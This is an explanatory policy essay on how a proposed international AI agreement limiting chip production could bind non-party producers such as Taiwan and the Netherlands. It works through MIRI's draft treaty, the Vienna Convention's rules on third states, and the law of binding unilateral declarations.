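# Binding chip-producing states that stand outside an international AI agreement

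## Chip producers that stand outside a treaty

Several proposals for an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would limit or monitor computing power, which in practice means the specialised chips companies use to train and run AI models. Such an agreement depends on the places that make these chips. Most of the advanced ones come from Taiwan, which in practice cannot join most treaties. Governments that want to limit AI computing power therefore have to work out whether a producer can accept an agreement's rules without joining it, and what would make the producer comply.

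The proposals start with chips because officials can count them. Anyone who holds a trained AI model can copy it at almost no cost and send it across a border unseen. A data-centre chip is an expensive physical object that very few factories can make. If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a draft treaty with explanatory notes. The notes argue for monitoring on the grounds that the supply chain is narrow, that a government would struggle to rebuild it in secret, and that inspectors could tell an AI chip from a smartphone chip by its large memory and its circuits for multiplying matrices. They also put the working life of an AI chip at only a few years. If so, whoever controls new production will soon control most of the chips in use. MIRI's technical governance team published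 a separate model treaty, the MIRI draft agreement, in November 2025.

### From design to server

Nvidia, an American company, designs the vast majority of AI chips but owns no fabs, the plants that make chips on silicon wafers. It sends its design files to a contract manufacturer, usually Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes only chips that its customers have designed.

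The fab needs lithography machines to print the design. They project the pattern onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material, one layer at a time. The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, builds EUV machines.

Between exposures, the fab etches the wafer and deposits new material on it, over hundreds of steps, until the wafer carries many copies of the logic die, which is the processor itself. According to the notes in If Anyone Builds It, TSMC has around 90 percent of the market for the most advanced logic, and most AI chips come from versions of its five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants support. (The nanometre figures are names for generations of technology, with smaller numbers for newer ones.) However, TSMC told investors in October 2026 that it was converting some of its five-nanometre equipment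 to three-nanometre production, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意*.

A fast processor needs data quickly, so chipmakers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside it. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all HBM.

Advanced packaging then joins the logic die and the memory stacks. In TSMC's version, Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS), machines mount them side by side on a thin layer that wires them together. AI chips widely use CoWoS, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) notes, and TSMC cannot meet demand even though it adds capacity every year. In October 2026 the company was still evaluating what advanced packaging to build in the United States. Until packaging lines there run at scale, logic dies from American fabs may still have to cross the Pacific to be made into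 working AI chips.

At the end of the supply chain, electronics manufacturers mount the packaged chips on boards and build the boards into servers. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn and Quanta do much of this work, though their plants are spread over several countries. A newcomer would not need any scarce machines to do it.

The notes in If Anyone Builds It propose monitoring HBM production, logic fabrication and every later step, along with key inputs such as EUV machines. Without Taiwan, this monitoring would miss most logic fabrication and much of the packaging. Without South Korea, it would miss most memory production. Without the Netherlands, the agreement would give its members no direct control over EUV machines, which every new advanced fab must buy.

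### How much of the production is in Taiwan

Most writers put Taiwan's share of advanced logic chips at about 90 percent. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) says Taiwan physically makes about that share of the most advanced logic chips. Bonnie Glaser (2026) puts it at over 90 percent in her introduction to *Next-Generation Perspectives on Taiwan*, a German Marshall Fund collection. Semafor gives a similar figure for TSMC as a company, which is a slightly different measure now that TSMC runs an advanced fab in Arizona.

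Taiwan's share also depends heavily on which processes count as advanced. TrendForce, a market research firm, includes every process from the 16- and 14-nanometre generation onwards. By that measure, Taiwan had 71 percent of the world's advanced capacity in 2021, according to I-Connect007's *U.S. to Hold Over 20% of Advanced Semiconductor Capacity by 2030*. It had 68 percent in 2023 and was projected to have 60 percent by 2027, according to Evertiq's *Taiwan’s foundry capacity share projected to decline to 41%*. The narrower count is the relevant one for AI chips, because their designers use five-nanometre and newer processes.

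TSMC is expanding production outside Taiwan. Its first Arizona fab has made four-nanometre chips in volume since the last quarter of 2024, according to its annual report for 2025. The second should begin volume production in the third quarter of 2027, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reported that the third fab would receive its equipment from September 2027 and that site preparation had begun for a fourth. In July 2026 TSMC added $100 billion to the $165 billion it had already committed to Arizona, enough for about four fabs beyond the six then planned, according to Fortune (2026). TSMC's second plant in Japan should make three-nanometre chips from 2028. Its plant under construction in Dresden, Germany, will make only older generations of chips.

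TSMC is building even faster in Taiwan. Of the nearly 20 fabs and packaging plants it had in development in October 2026, 13 were in Taiwan and five or six were overseas. TSMC said in July 2025 that Arizona would have around 30 percent of its capacity for two-nanometre and newer chips once the plants then planned were complete, according to a Nikkei Asia report carried in MacDailyNews' *Apple Silicon supplier TSMC to speed up construction of American chip plants* (2025). Lien Hsien-ming, who heads a Taiwanese economic research institute, expected less than 15 percent of the company's most advanced production to be in the United States by 2029, according to IntelliNews' *Limited shift of TSMC’s advanced chips to US expected* (2026). The two estimates are compatible, because TrendForce expected the last three of the six Arizona fabs to start mass production only after 2030.

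President Trump claimed in July 2026 that the American share of chip production would reach 50 percent. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, replied that TSMC had 16 plants under construction or planned in Taiwan and that the United States could never build as many (TechNews, *經長：台積電在台灣將建 16 座廠，美國怎麼蓋都達不到*, 2026).

For a treaty, a fab's location matters more than its ownership. A Taiwanese-owned fab in Phoenix operates under US law, so the United States, if it were a party, could admit inspectors there without Taiwan's permission. Each production line that moves to Arizona or Japan therefore slightly narrows the gap in an agreement's coverage. But if an agreement were concluded in the next few years, most advanced logic production would still be in Taiwan, under Taiwanese jurisdiction.

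### Barred and unwilling non-parties

A state is a party to a treaty if it has agreed to be bound by it and the treaty is in force for that state. States that take part in the negotiations usually sign the text and then ratify it. A state that comes later can join through a formal act called accession. A state that has done none of this is a non-party, and the treaty generally places no duties on it.

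Governments stay outside treaties for different reasons, and for chip producers the reason matters. Taiwan might be willing to follow an agreement's rules, and might even ask to join, but it is barred from signing. It lacks a legal form in which to make a promise that other governments can rely on.

South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan, by contrast, are members of the United Nations and could accede to an AI agreement on the day it opened. None of them has refused one, but any of them might, because each has companies with a great deal to lose from limits on chip sales. Offering a legal way to join would not help with a producer that had decided to stay out, because it would already have one. The other governments would have to change its reasons for staying out.

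Evidence about one case is therefore only a limited guide to the other. If Taiwan has followed rules that it had no chance to sign, this shows what a government may do when it wants to be let in, but not that a government that has turned down an invitation would do the same. Both cases could also apply to Taiwan, which might be barred from an agreement and also unwilling to join if the limits threatened its largest industry.

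### Taiwan's position since 1971

Taiwan's exclusion goes back to the Chinese civil war. The government of the Republic of China, under Chiang Kai-shek, lost the mainland to the Communists in 1949 and moved to Taiwan, but it kept China's seat at the United Nations until 25 October 1971, when the General Assembly adopted Resolution 2758. The resolution restored all the rights of the People's Republic of China, recognised its government's representatives as the only legitimate representatives of China to the United Nations, and expelled "the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek" from the UN and all related organisations. The text does not contain the word Taiwan, and Beijing, Taipei and Washington disagree about what it settles beyond who holds China's seat.

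*Global Non-Proliferation and the Taiwan Dilemma* (Kassenova, 2012) says that Taiwan cannot be a party to the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons because it is not a UN member. The conclusion is right, but UN membership is not strictly the test. Switzerland joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1977 and the UN only in 2002. The obstacle for Taiwan is other governments' refusal to recognise it as a state. Many treaties are open only to states, and a state accedes by lodging a document with a depositary, the office that keeps the treaty's records. For many treaties the depositary is the UN Secretary-General, who follows the General Assembly on what counts as a state and who represents it, and so could not accept an accession document from Taiwan.

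Beijing regards Taiwan as a province of the People's Republic and could claim that its own accession covered the island. That claim would not get inspectors into a fab in Hsinchu, because Beijing does not control who enters it.

Taiwan is excluded from more than formal treaties. Kassenova notes that it cannot be considered for membership in the four multilateral export control regimes, which are voluntary groups of supplier countries, and that it has no access to Interpol's police communication system. She argues that because Taiwan has no formal obligations under these arrangements, other governments have limited means of holding it to account.

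Taiwan belongs to a few international bodies whose rules or history allow its membership, though rarely under a name it chose. The World Trade Organization (WTO) admits customs territories that run their own trade policy, whether or not they are states, and Taiwan joined in 2002 as the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu. It is called Chinese Taipei in the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), whose members are called economies. The Asian Development Bank, which the Republic of China helped to found in 1966, lists it as "Taipei,China".

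Full membership in an international body does not guarantee that Taiwan can take part in its meetings. Taiwan withdrew from the WTO's ministerial conference in Cameroon in March 2026 after the host government issued travel documents that called it a province of China. According to Glaser, this was the first time Taiwan had been shut out of a forum in which it is a full member. That year was also its tenth in a row outside the World Health Assembly. Drafters of an AI agreement could copy the WTO's wording and open the agreement to territories as well as states, but the Cameroon episode suggests that Beijing would contest Taiwan's participation at each meeting.

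### Four routes that do not need accession

Four routes remain for a government that has not joined an agreement, or for the parties that want its cooperation.

The simplest option is a declaration of adherence, in which the producer's government publicly states that it will follow the treaty's rules. The declaration needs no counterparty or depositary, so nobody can refuse to receive it. But without a counterparty, the government may feel free to withdraw it, and the declaration alone does not give inspectors access to factories.

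An inspection agreement provides that access. The producer's government contracts with the inspecting body, and if necessary with a third government that vouches for the arrangement, while the treaty stays closed to the producer. Taiwan has had such an agreement since 1971, when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Republic of China and the United States concluded a trilateral safeguards agreement. Under it, the IAEA checks that Taiwan does not divert nuclear material to weapons.

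A government outside a treaty can write the treaty's limits into its own statutes and licensing rules, which its courts and customs officers then enforce against companies. Kassenova reports that Taiwan has done this for all four export control regimes, putting the items they control on its national control list although it belongs to none of them. She attributes this partly to Taipei's wish to be seen as a member of the international community and partly to its high-tech trade's dependence on a reputation for reliability. Both motives would be weaker in a country that already had international recognition and had chosen not to join the treaty.

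The remaining option is pressure through trade and supply, the only one of the four that does not require the producer's consent at the outset. The draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It would let parties sell AI chips and chipmaking equipment to one another but not to non-parties. A ban on chip sales puts pressure on countries that buy chips. Taiwan sells them, so the parties would have to apply pressure through its inputs and its customers. Taiwan is vulnerable on both counts, because TSMC cannot equip a new advanced fab without ASML's machines, and customers based in North America brought in 75 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2025. But the parties would be threatening the source of their own chips. If the Netherlands refused to join, they would be threatening the only maker of EUV machines.

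## What has been proposed for Taiwan and other non-parties

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which presents MIRI's draft agreement with commentary, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would encourage Taiwan to declare that it considers itself bound by the agreement's principles. They would also encourage it to accept routine inspections, challenge inspections (short-notice visits to a suspected site) or both. Their model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose principles Taiwan says it follows, together with the trilateral safeguards agreement. The proposal takes up two short paragraphs in the commentary on Article III, which sets up the agreement's institutions. None of the draft's fifteen articles mentions Taiwan or provides for such an arrangement.

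The nuclear precedent is also less close than they suggest. They describe Taiwan as adhering to the NPT without having signed it, but the Republic of China signed the treaty in 1968 and ratified it in 1970, while it still held China's seat at the United Nations. Taiwan's nuclear commitments therefore began as those of an ordinary party, whereas it would be outside an AI agreement from the start.

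### What the draft asks of its parties

The draft is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every cognitive task, until researchers can do so safely. The United States and China would lead the coalition and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council, which acts by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the monitoring, and either Council member could veto its decisions.

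Parties would limit the computation a developer may use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. They would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.

To make these limits enforceable, Article V would have each party move every large set of AI chips into declared, monitored facilities. A set counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. This threshold is based on the training limits. At half their peak speed in eight-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. They would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so the owner of an undeclared set that small could not practically finish a prohibited run. Scher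 and colleagues did not set the threshold lower, partly because small clusters are hard to find and partly to spare hobbyists, though they think it might have to fall to eight chips.

This threshold would apply to chip producers as well as data centres. A single Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack exceeds it, so a Taiwanese factory that assembles these racks would routinely hold covered clusters. Parties would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, at home or abroad, and wait for the Technical Body's approval.

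### The rules applied to a compliant Taiwan

Suppose the United States, China, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan are parties, and Taipei has declared its adherence and admitted inspectors to every TSMC plant that could make AI chips.

The monitoring rules in Article VI cover every step from fabrication to assembly. If the Technical Body cannot monitor a plant, the plant must stop producing AI chips until monitoring is possible. This rule depends on whether inspectors are present, not on whether Taiwan has signed the agreement, so TSMC's plants in Taiwan would pass.

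Article I of the agreement allows only parties to "own or operate AI chips and manufacturing capabilities" that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. A five-nanometre fab fits that description even with inspectors present, because the test is what the fab could do without them. A non-party Taiwan could therefore never operate such a fab without violating the agreement's terms, however faithfully it complied with the rest. The agreement could not bind Taiwan directly, but its parties would have committed to denying Taiwan this capacity.

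Article VI then restricts what parties may sell. If ASML applied to ship an EUV machine to a new TSMC fab in Tainan, the Technical Body would start from a presumption of denial because the buyer is outside the agreement. The same presumption would apply to logic dies that TSMC makes in Arizona and flies to Taiwan for packaging. Memory stacks from South Korea would probably count as non-AI advanced chips, which parties may send to a non-party only with the Technical Body's authorisation. Applied literally, the text would therefore stop TSMC's expansion in Taiwan and interrupt the packaging of chips made in the United States.

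A presumption of denial is weaker than a ban. It would let the Technical Body approve ASML's sale based on Taiwan's inspection record, provided that neither the United States nor China vetoed the decision, whereas Article I allows no such discretion.

The trade rules also cover parties' sales but not their purchases. If Taiwan refused every inspection, American companies could keep buying its chips without breaching those rules. Its plants would then be required to stop production, but the draft does not specify who would enforce this. Taiwan would face the same presumption on new equipment whether or not it complied.

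The conflict looks like an oversight. Scher and colleagues would accept the risks of chipmaking only where the chips are monitored, and they want the right to make and hold chips to be a reason for joining. They treat equipment more strictly than chips because a chip is useful for a few years, while a fab can make new ones for many. A country might otherwise join, build up an industry and withdraw. They treat membership as a proxy for monitoring, which works for most countries because a state that wants chips can sign and let inspectors in. Taiwan can let inspectors in but cannot sign, so a reward for complying would give it an incentive that a reward for joining does not.

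### Wording that would close the gap

The parties could solve this by treating certain non-parties as parties. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has a compliance exemption of this kind. In the MIRI draft agreement, the clause might read:

> For the purposes of Articles I, V and VI, a jurisdiction that is not a Party shall count as a Party while (a) its authorities have declared in writing that they apply Articles I and IV to X, (b) an inspection arrangement with the Coalition Technical Body is in force there, and (c) the Coalition Technical Body has certified its compliance within the past twelve months.

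Using the word "jurisdiction" avoids the question of whether Taiwan is a state. Article I already uses the term, in the phrase "non-Party states and jurisdictions". The sales rules, however, refer to non-party states and to entities "outside a Party State", so Beijing could argue that TSMC is inside a party state, China. That reading would exempt TSMC from the rules on non-parties, but it would also make Beijing responsible for declaring TSMC's plants.

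Listing the articles matters because Taipei could promise in good faith to follow the agreement's "principles" and still reject Articles VI and VIII. Article VI would allow the Executive Council to cap the world's yearly output of AI chips, and most of any cut would fall on TSMC. Article VIII restricts research into better ways of making AI chips, and TSMC relies on that research to stay ahead of its competitors.

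The inspection arrangement would also need terms for ending it. A party that withdraws must give twelve months' notice and, under supervision, give up or disable its covered clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. If Taiwan gets a party's rights, the parties will presumably want the same notice from it, and perhaps the same promise to dismantle its fabs. That promise would be a lot to ask, because Taiwan's economy depends on the fabs.

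Even with such a clause, China could still block TSMC's purchases. Sales of AI chips between parties are presumed approved, but each sale of chipmaking equipment requires the consensus of the Executive Council, so every EUV machine bound for Taiwan would need China's consent. China could also veto the yearly certificate. To prevent this, the drafters could provide that a certificate stands unless the whole Council agrees to revoke it, and that inspected fabs may replace worn-out machines without a Council vote. But the United States could then block revocation by itself, even if Taiwan had begun to cheat. New capacity could still require consensus, which would address the concern that countries might build up capacity and then withdraw.

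These changes could be made quickly if the two governments wanted them, because amendments take effect once the Council agrees. The draft also has no article on how a government joins, so wording like the WTO's could still be added, though the other parties would have to admit Taiwan.

### China's role in inspections

China's seat on the Executive Council affects inspections as well as trade. A challenge inspection needs the Council's consensus, so China and the United States could each block an inspection in Taiwan that the other wanted. Once the Council approves an inspection, the government concerned has 24 hours to open the site. A party may reject individual inspectors and need not accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. Taiwan would not be a party, so it would have these protections only if its own arrangement included them.

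The draft's information-sharing rules are harder to reconcile with inspections at TSMC. Under Article X, the Technical Body must give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, including inspection results, and may not filter it. The draft requires the Technical Body's information division to protect commercial secrets, but the two governments would still receive them. Inspection records from Taiwan's fabs would therefore go to China, which is trying to build a competing chip industry. To be acceptable to Taiwan, an arrangement would probably have to limit what the Technical Body shares, for example to a finding that a plant's output matches its declarations.

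The version of the draft on the If Anyone Builds It website avoids much of this. Its Executive Council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and can approve a challenge inspection by simple majority. China would have one vote and no veto. The inspectors would work for an international agency, which this version does not require to give its whole file to any government. Equipment sales between parties depend on an assessment of the buyer's reliability and do not require consensus. But the restrictions on non-parties in Articles I and VI are the same in both versions, so Taiwan would still need the extra clause.

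Both drafts also permit force. If a party has credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, is working towards superintelligence in breach of the rules, Article XII lets it take "Protective Actions", up to and including sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. In the MIRI draft agreement, the other parties promise not to treat a measured action as aggression. The article rules out annexation, permanent occupation and using the agreement as a pretext for seizing territory. Making chips would not qualify, because the activity must be aimed at superintelligence. But China, one of the two governments on the Council, claims Taiwan as its territory. The Council reviews each action afterwards, and if its consensus rule applies to these reviews, it could not find against China without China's vote. Treating Taiwan as a party would not remove this risk, because Article XII applies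 to parties too.

### Compliance tests in other proposals

An earlier design, jurisdictional certification, would have made trade restrictions depend on compliance from the start. Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed it in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would certify that a jurisdiction, rather than a company, regulates AI to an agreed standard. Governments would refuse imports that depend on AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to export specialised hardware to them.

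Certification could help Taiwan only if the organisation agreed to assess it. The proposal draws on three existing bodies, none of which has Taiwan as a member. Two are the UN agencies for civil aviation and shipping. The third, the Financial Action Task Force, sets standards against money laundering. Taiwan belongs to an associated regional group under the name Chinese Taipei, and the group assesses it against those standards. An AI organisation could assess Taiwan's chip controls in the same way.

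Haydn Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), also requires an international agency to find that a state complies with safeguards before parties export large quantities of the best AI chips to it. Elsewhere Belfield describes the agreement as restricting the access of "non-participating states", which would make participation the test instead. Taiwan could pass the compliance test without joining, but it might fail a participation test even if it complied with the safeguards. Either version would mainly affect countries that buy chips.

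Export controls can avoid the question of Taiwan's status. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests that members could share a list of either the countries that may receive chips or those that may not. If the list named forbidden destinations, ASML could sell to TSMC unless Taiwan was added, and no member would have to take a position on Taiwan's status. A list of permitted destinations would require members to agree to add Taiwan. Scher and Thiergart warn that either kind of agreement would be hard to protect against a country that later decided to break it.

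Other work relies on production limits without settling Taiwan's legal position. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* (2025), by Al Ramiah and colleagues, combines export controls, production caps and tracking of chips through the supply chain. A worldwide production cap could not hold unless it covered Taiwan's fabs, whatever Taiwan's legal position.

Proposals from 2026 mostly keep the MIRI rules. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) would halt production at any fab that inspectors cannot track, and would presume denial for transfers of chips and equipment "outside the regime". An inspected Taiwan is inside the regime if the term means the area under tracking, but outside it if the term means the list of parties, in which case the problem with ASML's machine returns. The treaty scenario in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives a verification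 body the right to inspect only in signatory states, so TSMC's plants in Taiwan would need a separate arrangement. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of its own draft would shut down any chip plant that inspectors could not monitor, and it names TSMC but does not mention Taiwan.

Governments have already found an informal way to include Taiwan in Pax Silica, the US-led declaration on chip supply chains. Taiwan takes part as a "non-signatory participant" and sent a deputy minister to the June 2026 summit, according to Focus Taiwan. Because the declaration is non-binding, nobody had to decide how to enforce Taiwan's promises.

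### Producers that could join but refuse

A common objection to the MIRI draft agreement is that countries outside it could still build superintelligence, and that nobody will give up a lead in AI only to be overtaken. The MIRI Technical Governance Team answers this objection in a post, but accepts that even harmless non-parties would create problems for the coalition. The coalition would have to watch them, researchers might move there, and their companies could undercut companies that bear the cost of monitoring.

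The team replies that a country without chips can do little, and that hardly any outsider could make its own once China, the United States and their close allies had joined. This is convincing for countries that have to buy their chips, but much less so for the producers, because it assumes that they have already joined. The team seems aware of this, since it names Taiwan and the Netherlands among the "key players" the agreement needs. Its preferred remedy is to bring non-parties into the agreement, but the post does not discuss the fact that the Netherlands can become a party and Taiwan cannot.

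Scher and colleagues would offer reluctant states access to the coalition's computing clusters and help with the cost of monitoring. States that still refused would face import bans on their AI services, restrictions on supplies for their chip industries and, if necessary, sanctions. The team expects that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly every other state this way. South Korea, though, would probably lose memory sales by joining, and access to someone else's data centres would not make up for that loss.

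Scher and colleagues cite North Korea and Iran as historical examples of pressure, but note that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme. Unlike the Netherlands, neither country supplied anything that the governments imposing sanctions could not get elsewhere.

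## Legal evidence: what can bind a government that has not joined

States cannot impose duties on an outsider by writing them into a treaty. If the Netherlands stayed out of an AI agreement, it could keep letting ASML sell EUV machines to anyone, whatever the parties had agreed. The rule is in Article 34 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which codifies how states make, interpret and end treaties. The United States never ratified the Convention, but governments and courts treat most of its rules as customary law that binds every state.

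The Convention calls a state outside a given treaty a "third state". Articles 35 to 38 set out how such a state can still acquire duties or rights under the treaty.

### Consent under the Vienna Convention

Under Article 35, a treaty creates an obligation for a third state only if the parties intend one of its provisions to do so and the third state expressly accepts the obligation in writing. Compliance alone, even for years, would not be enough.

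The MIRI draft agreement does not meet the first condition, because it has no provision through which a non-party could take on its duties. If Taipei wrote to the Coalition Technical Body accepting Article VI, on chip production, the letter might bind Taiwan as a unilateral promise, but it would not create an obligation under Article 35. The parties would first have to add a clause meant for non-parties, and China, as a party, would have to agree to it.

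A third state can acquire rights more easily than obligations. Under Article 36, the parties only have to intend to grant the right, and the third state is presumed to assent unless it indicates otherwise. A state that exercises the right must also meet the conditions attached to it. Drafters could use this rule to write a compliance exemption that gives outsiders a right to buy chipmaking equipment on condition that they admit inspectors. A chip-producing state that bought an EUV machine under the clause would have to let the inspectors in.

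Leaving could be harder for a third state than for a party. A party to the MIRI draft agreement can withdraw on twelve months' notice. Under Article 37 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, revoking or changing an obligation that a third state has accepted requires the consent of the parties and the third state, unless they have agreed otherwise. If Taiwan accepted duties under Article 35 without an exit term, it would need the consent of every party, including China, to end them.

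Article 38 leaves open the possibility that a treaty rule will bind outsiders as custom, which can happen if states generally follow the rule and believe that the law requires them to. Custom can form quickly. In 1945 President Truman claimed the resources of the continental shelf off the American coast, other governments made similar claims, and by 1958 the principle was in a Geneva convention. But the shelf rule benefited every coastal state, whereas limits on AI chips would cost the producers money. A state that objects to a new custom from the start is also generally exempt from it. Custom is therefore unlikely to bind a producer that has refused to join.

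The Convention also limits how the parties can press for consent. Article 52 makes a treaty void if a state's consent was obtained by a threat or use of force that violates the UN Charter. The article does not mention economic pressure. The conference that adopted the Convention condemned such pressure only in a separate declaration. South Korea's consent would therefore stand even if the parties had won it by threatening tariffs. Consent won by threatening to bomb fabs would probably be void, and Article XII of the MIRI draft agreement allows strikes on AI hardware in some circumstances.

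### When a government's own promise binds it

A government can also bind itself, without the parties' help, by making a public promise. The main authority is a dispute that began in 1973, when Australia and New Zealand sued France to stop it from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. France refused to appear, but between June and October 1974 its president and ministers made a series of public statements indicating that the 1974 tests would be its last in the atmosphere.

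The International Court of Justice (1974) ruled that these statements had bound France, so the two applicants already had what they wanted and the Court did not need to decide their claims. A state that publicly declares something with the intention of being bound is legally required to act accordingly. The declaration may be oral or written, and it is binding even if nobody offers anything in return, accepts it or replies to it.

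None of the French statements was worded as a legal promise. France told New Zealand in an early note that the tests would be the last of their kind "in the normal course of events", and Australia's attorney-general told the Australian Senate in September that France had given no binding undertaking. The International Court of Justice nevertheless held that France had bound itself. It read the statements of the president and his ministers as a whole and noted that the later ones had dropped the qualification, an omission the defence minister had confirmed at a press conference.

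The Court may have been generous in finding that France intended to be bound. The commentary *Word Made Law* points out that the Court avoided ruling on whether the tests were illegal, and that France might well have ignored an unfavourable ruling. Later judgments have been stricter. In *Obligation to Negotiate Access to the Pacific Ocean* (2018), Bolivia argued, partly from Chile's own declarations, that Chile had bound itself to negotiate over Bolivia's access to the sea. The Court found that Chile had undertaken no such obligation.

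A 1986 judgment matters more for chip producers. Mali's president had told a journalist that his government would accept a mediation commission's ruling on its border with Burkina Faso, even if the ruling put the border through Mali's capital. A chamber of the Court held that this did not bind Mali, because the two countries could have made an ordinary agreement if they had wanted to be bound. France did not have that option, because it was dealing with many concerned states. By this reasoning, a court should be readier to find a binding promise in a declaration from Taiwan than in one from South Korea, because Taiwan cannot join the treaty and South Korea could.

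The International Law Commission's *Unilateral Acts of States* (2006) turned these cases into ten Guiding Principles. The Commission is a UN body of legal experts, and its principles are not themselves binding, but lawyers use them as a summary of the law. They contain four tests that a declaration on AI chips would have to meet:

- **Intent.** The declaration must be public and show a will to be bound. The text matters, and so do the circumstances and other states' reactions.
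- **Clarity.** Its terms must be clear and specific. If their scope is in doubt, the narrower reading prevails.
- **Authority.** Presidents, heads of government and foreign ministers can bind a state by virtue of their office. Other officials, such as an economy minister, can do so within their own field if the state has authorised them.
- **Revocability.** The state cannot withdraw the promise arbitrarily. Whether a withdrawal is arbitrary depends on any exit terms, on how far others have relied on the promise and on whether circumstances have changed fundamentally.

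When France resumed underground nuclear testing in the South Pacific in 1995, New Zealand asked the Court to reopen the 1974 case. The Court read its 1974 judgment narrowly and refused, because that judgment had dealt only with tests in the atmosphere.

Among the Commission's examples, Egypt is the closest to a chip producer. It nationalised the Suez Canal in 1956, and other countries, which depended on the canal much as they now depend on TSMC's fabs, wanted a guarantee of access. Egypt gave that guarantee in a public declaration in April 1957, which the Commission treats as a promise to the whole international community. Egypt also registered the declaration with the UN and agreed to let the International Court of Justice hear certain disputes about it. Taiwan could publish a similar declaration, but it could not register it with the UN or agree to have the Court hear disputes about it.

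### Three possible declarations

Suppose that the MIRI draft agreement has entered into force and that Taiwan's president wants to declare adherence to it. Leaving aside for now whether Taiwan counts as a state, the president would have the authority to bind it. The effect would then depend on the wording. A cautious adviser might suggest this:

> The Government supports the principles of the Agreement and shares its aims.

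This statement would create no legal obligation, because it expresses approval without identifying anything that Taiwan will do or stop doing. TSMC could open an unmonitored packaging line the next day without putting Taiwan in breach. Taipei would still have to be careful about later statements. If the president later told reporters that no unmonitored plant in Taiwan would make AI chips, a court might read the two statements together, as happened with France's statements, and find a commitment.

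Scher and colleagues propose something stronger, close to this:

> The Government considers itself bound by the principles of the Agreement.

The intent is now plain, but "principles" is vague, and a court would resolve doubts in Taiwan's favour. The ban on the largest training runs would probably count as a principle, because it is central to the agreement's purpose, but the cap on chip production probably would not. The sentence also would not clearly oblige Taiwan to admit inspectors.

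Naming the articles would remove most of this doubt. But some of the draft's rules depend on the Coalition Technical Body, which must approve each movement of AI chips. Under the Commission's principles, one state's declaration does not bind other states unless they clearly accept the obligations. Taiwan could promise to give 14 days' notice of every shipment, but that would not oblige the parties to have the Technical Body process the notices, or oblige the Netherlands to sell Taiwan equipment in return.

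A third wording would deal with inspections directly:

> The Government will admit inspectors of the Coalition Technical Body to every plant listed in Annex A, under the procedures in Annex B, within 24 hours of a written request. It may end this undertaking by giving twelve months' written notice.

This would meet all four tests, and turning inspectors away from a listed plant would be a breach. But the obligation would go no further than the text. Taiwan would not have promised to limit training runs or production, and a new fab in Tainan would be exempt until somebody added it to Annex A. The drafters could cover new fabs from the start by defining plants by what they can do, for example by including any plant that can make logic chips at five nanometres or below, or package them with HBM. To accept both the limits and the inspections, a government would need to combine this text with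 a list of articles.

The exit term protects both sides. Without it, Taiwan's freedom to withdraw would depend on the Commission's other factors, which include other states' reliance on the promise and any fundamental change of circumstances. If the Netherlands had let ASML deliver machines because Taiwan had promised inspections, an abrupt withdrawal would look arbitrary. A Chinese blockade might count as a fundamental change, but a fall in TSMC's profits almost certainly would not, because the Commission applies the strict limits of Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which requires an unforeseen change that radically transforms the remaining obligations.

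If the parties had also added a clause for non-parties, the same text could serve as Taiwan's written acceptance under Article 35. The parties would then have their own agreement with Taiwan. The exit term would matter even more in that case, because without it Article 37 would let each party block Taiwan's withdrawal.

### Whether the rules reach Taiwan

Both the Vienna Convention and the Commission's principles are about states. Whether Taiwan is a state depends partly on the legal effect of recognition. Under the constitutive theory, an entity becomes a state only when other states recognise it. Under the declaratory theory, it is a state if it has a population, a territory, a government and the capacity to deal with other states, and recognition only acknowledges this. In a November 2025 talk, *What Do Trade Agreements Say About Taiwan?*, the law professor Pasha Hsieh says that international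 lawyers generally accept the declaratory theory. If they are right and Taiwan meets the criteria, its declarations can bind it even though few governments recognise it.

Beijing rejects this conclusion and holds that the authorities in Taipei cannot make international commitments of their own. If Beijing claimed that its accession covered Taiwan, it could argue that Taiwan is not a third state and cite Article 29 of the Vienna Convention, which makes a treaty binding on a party's whole territory unless the parties intend otherwise.

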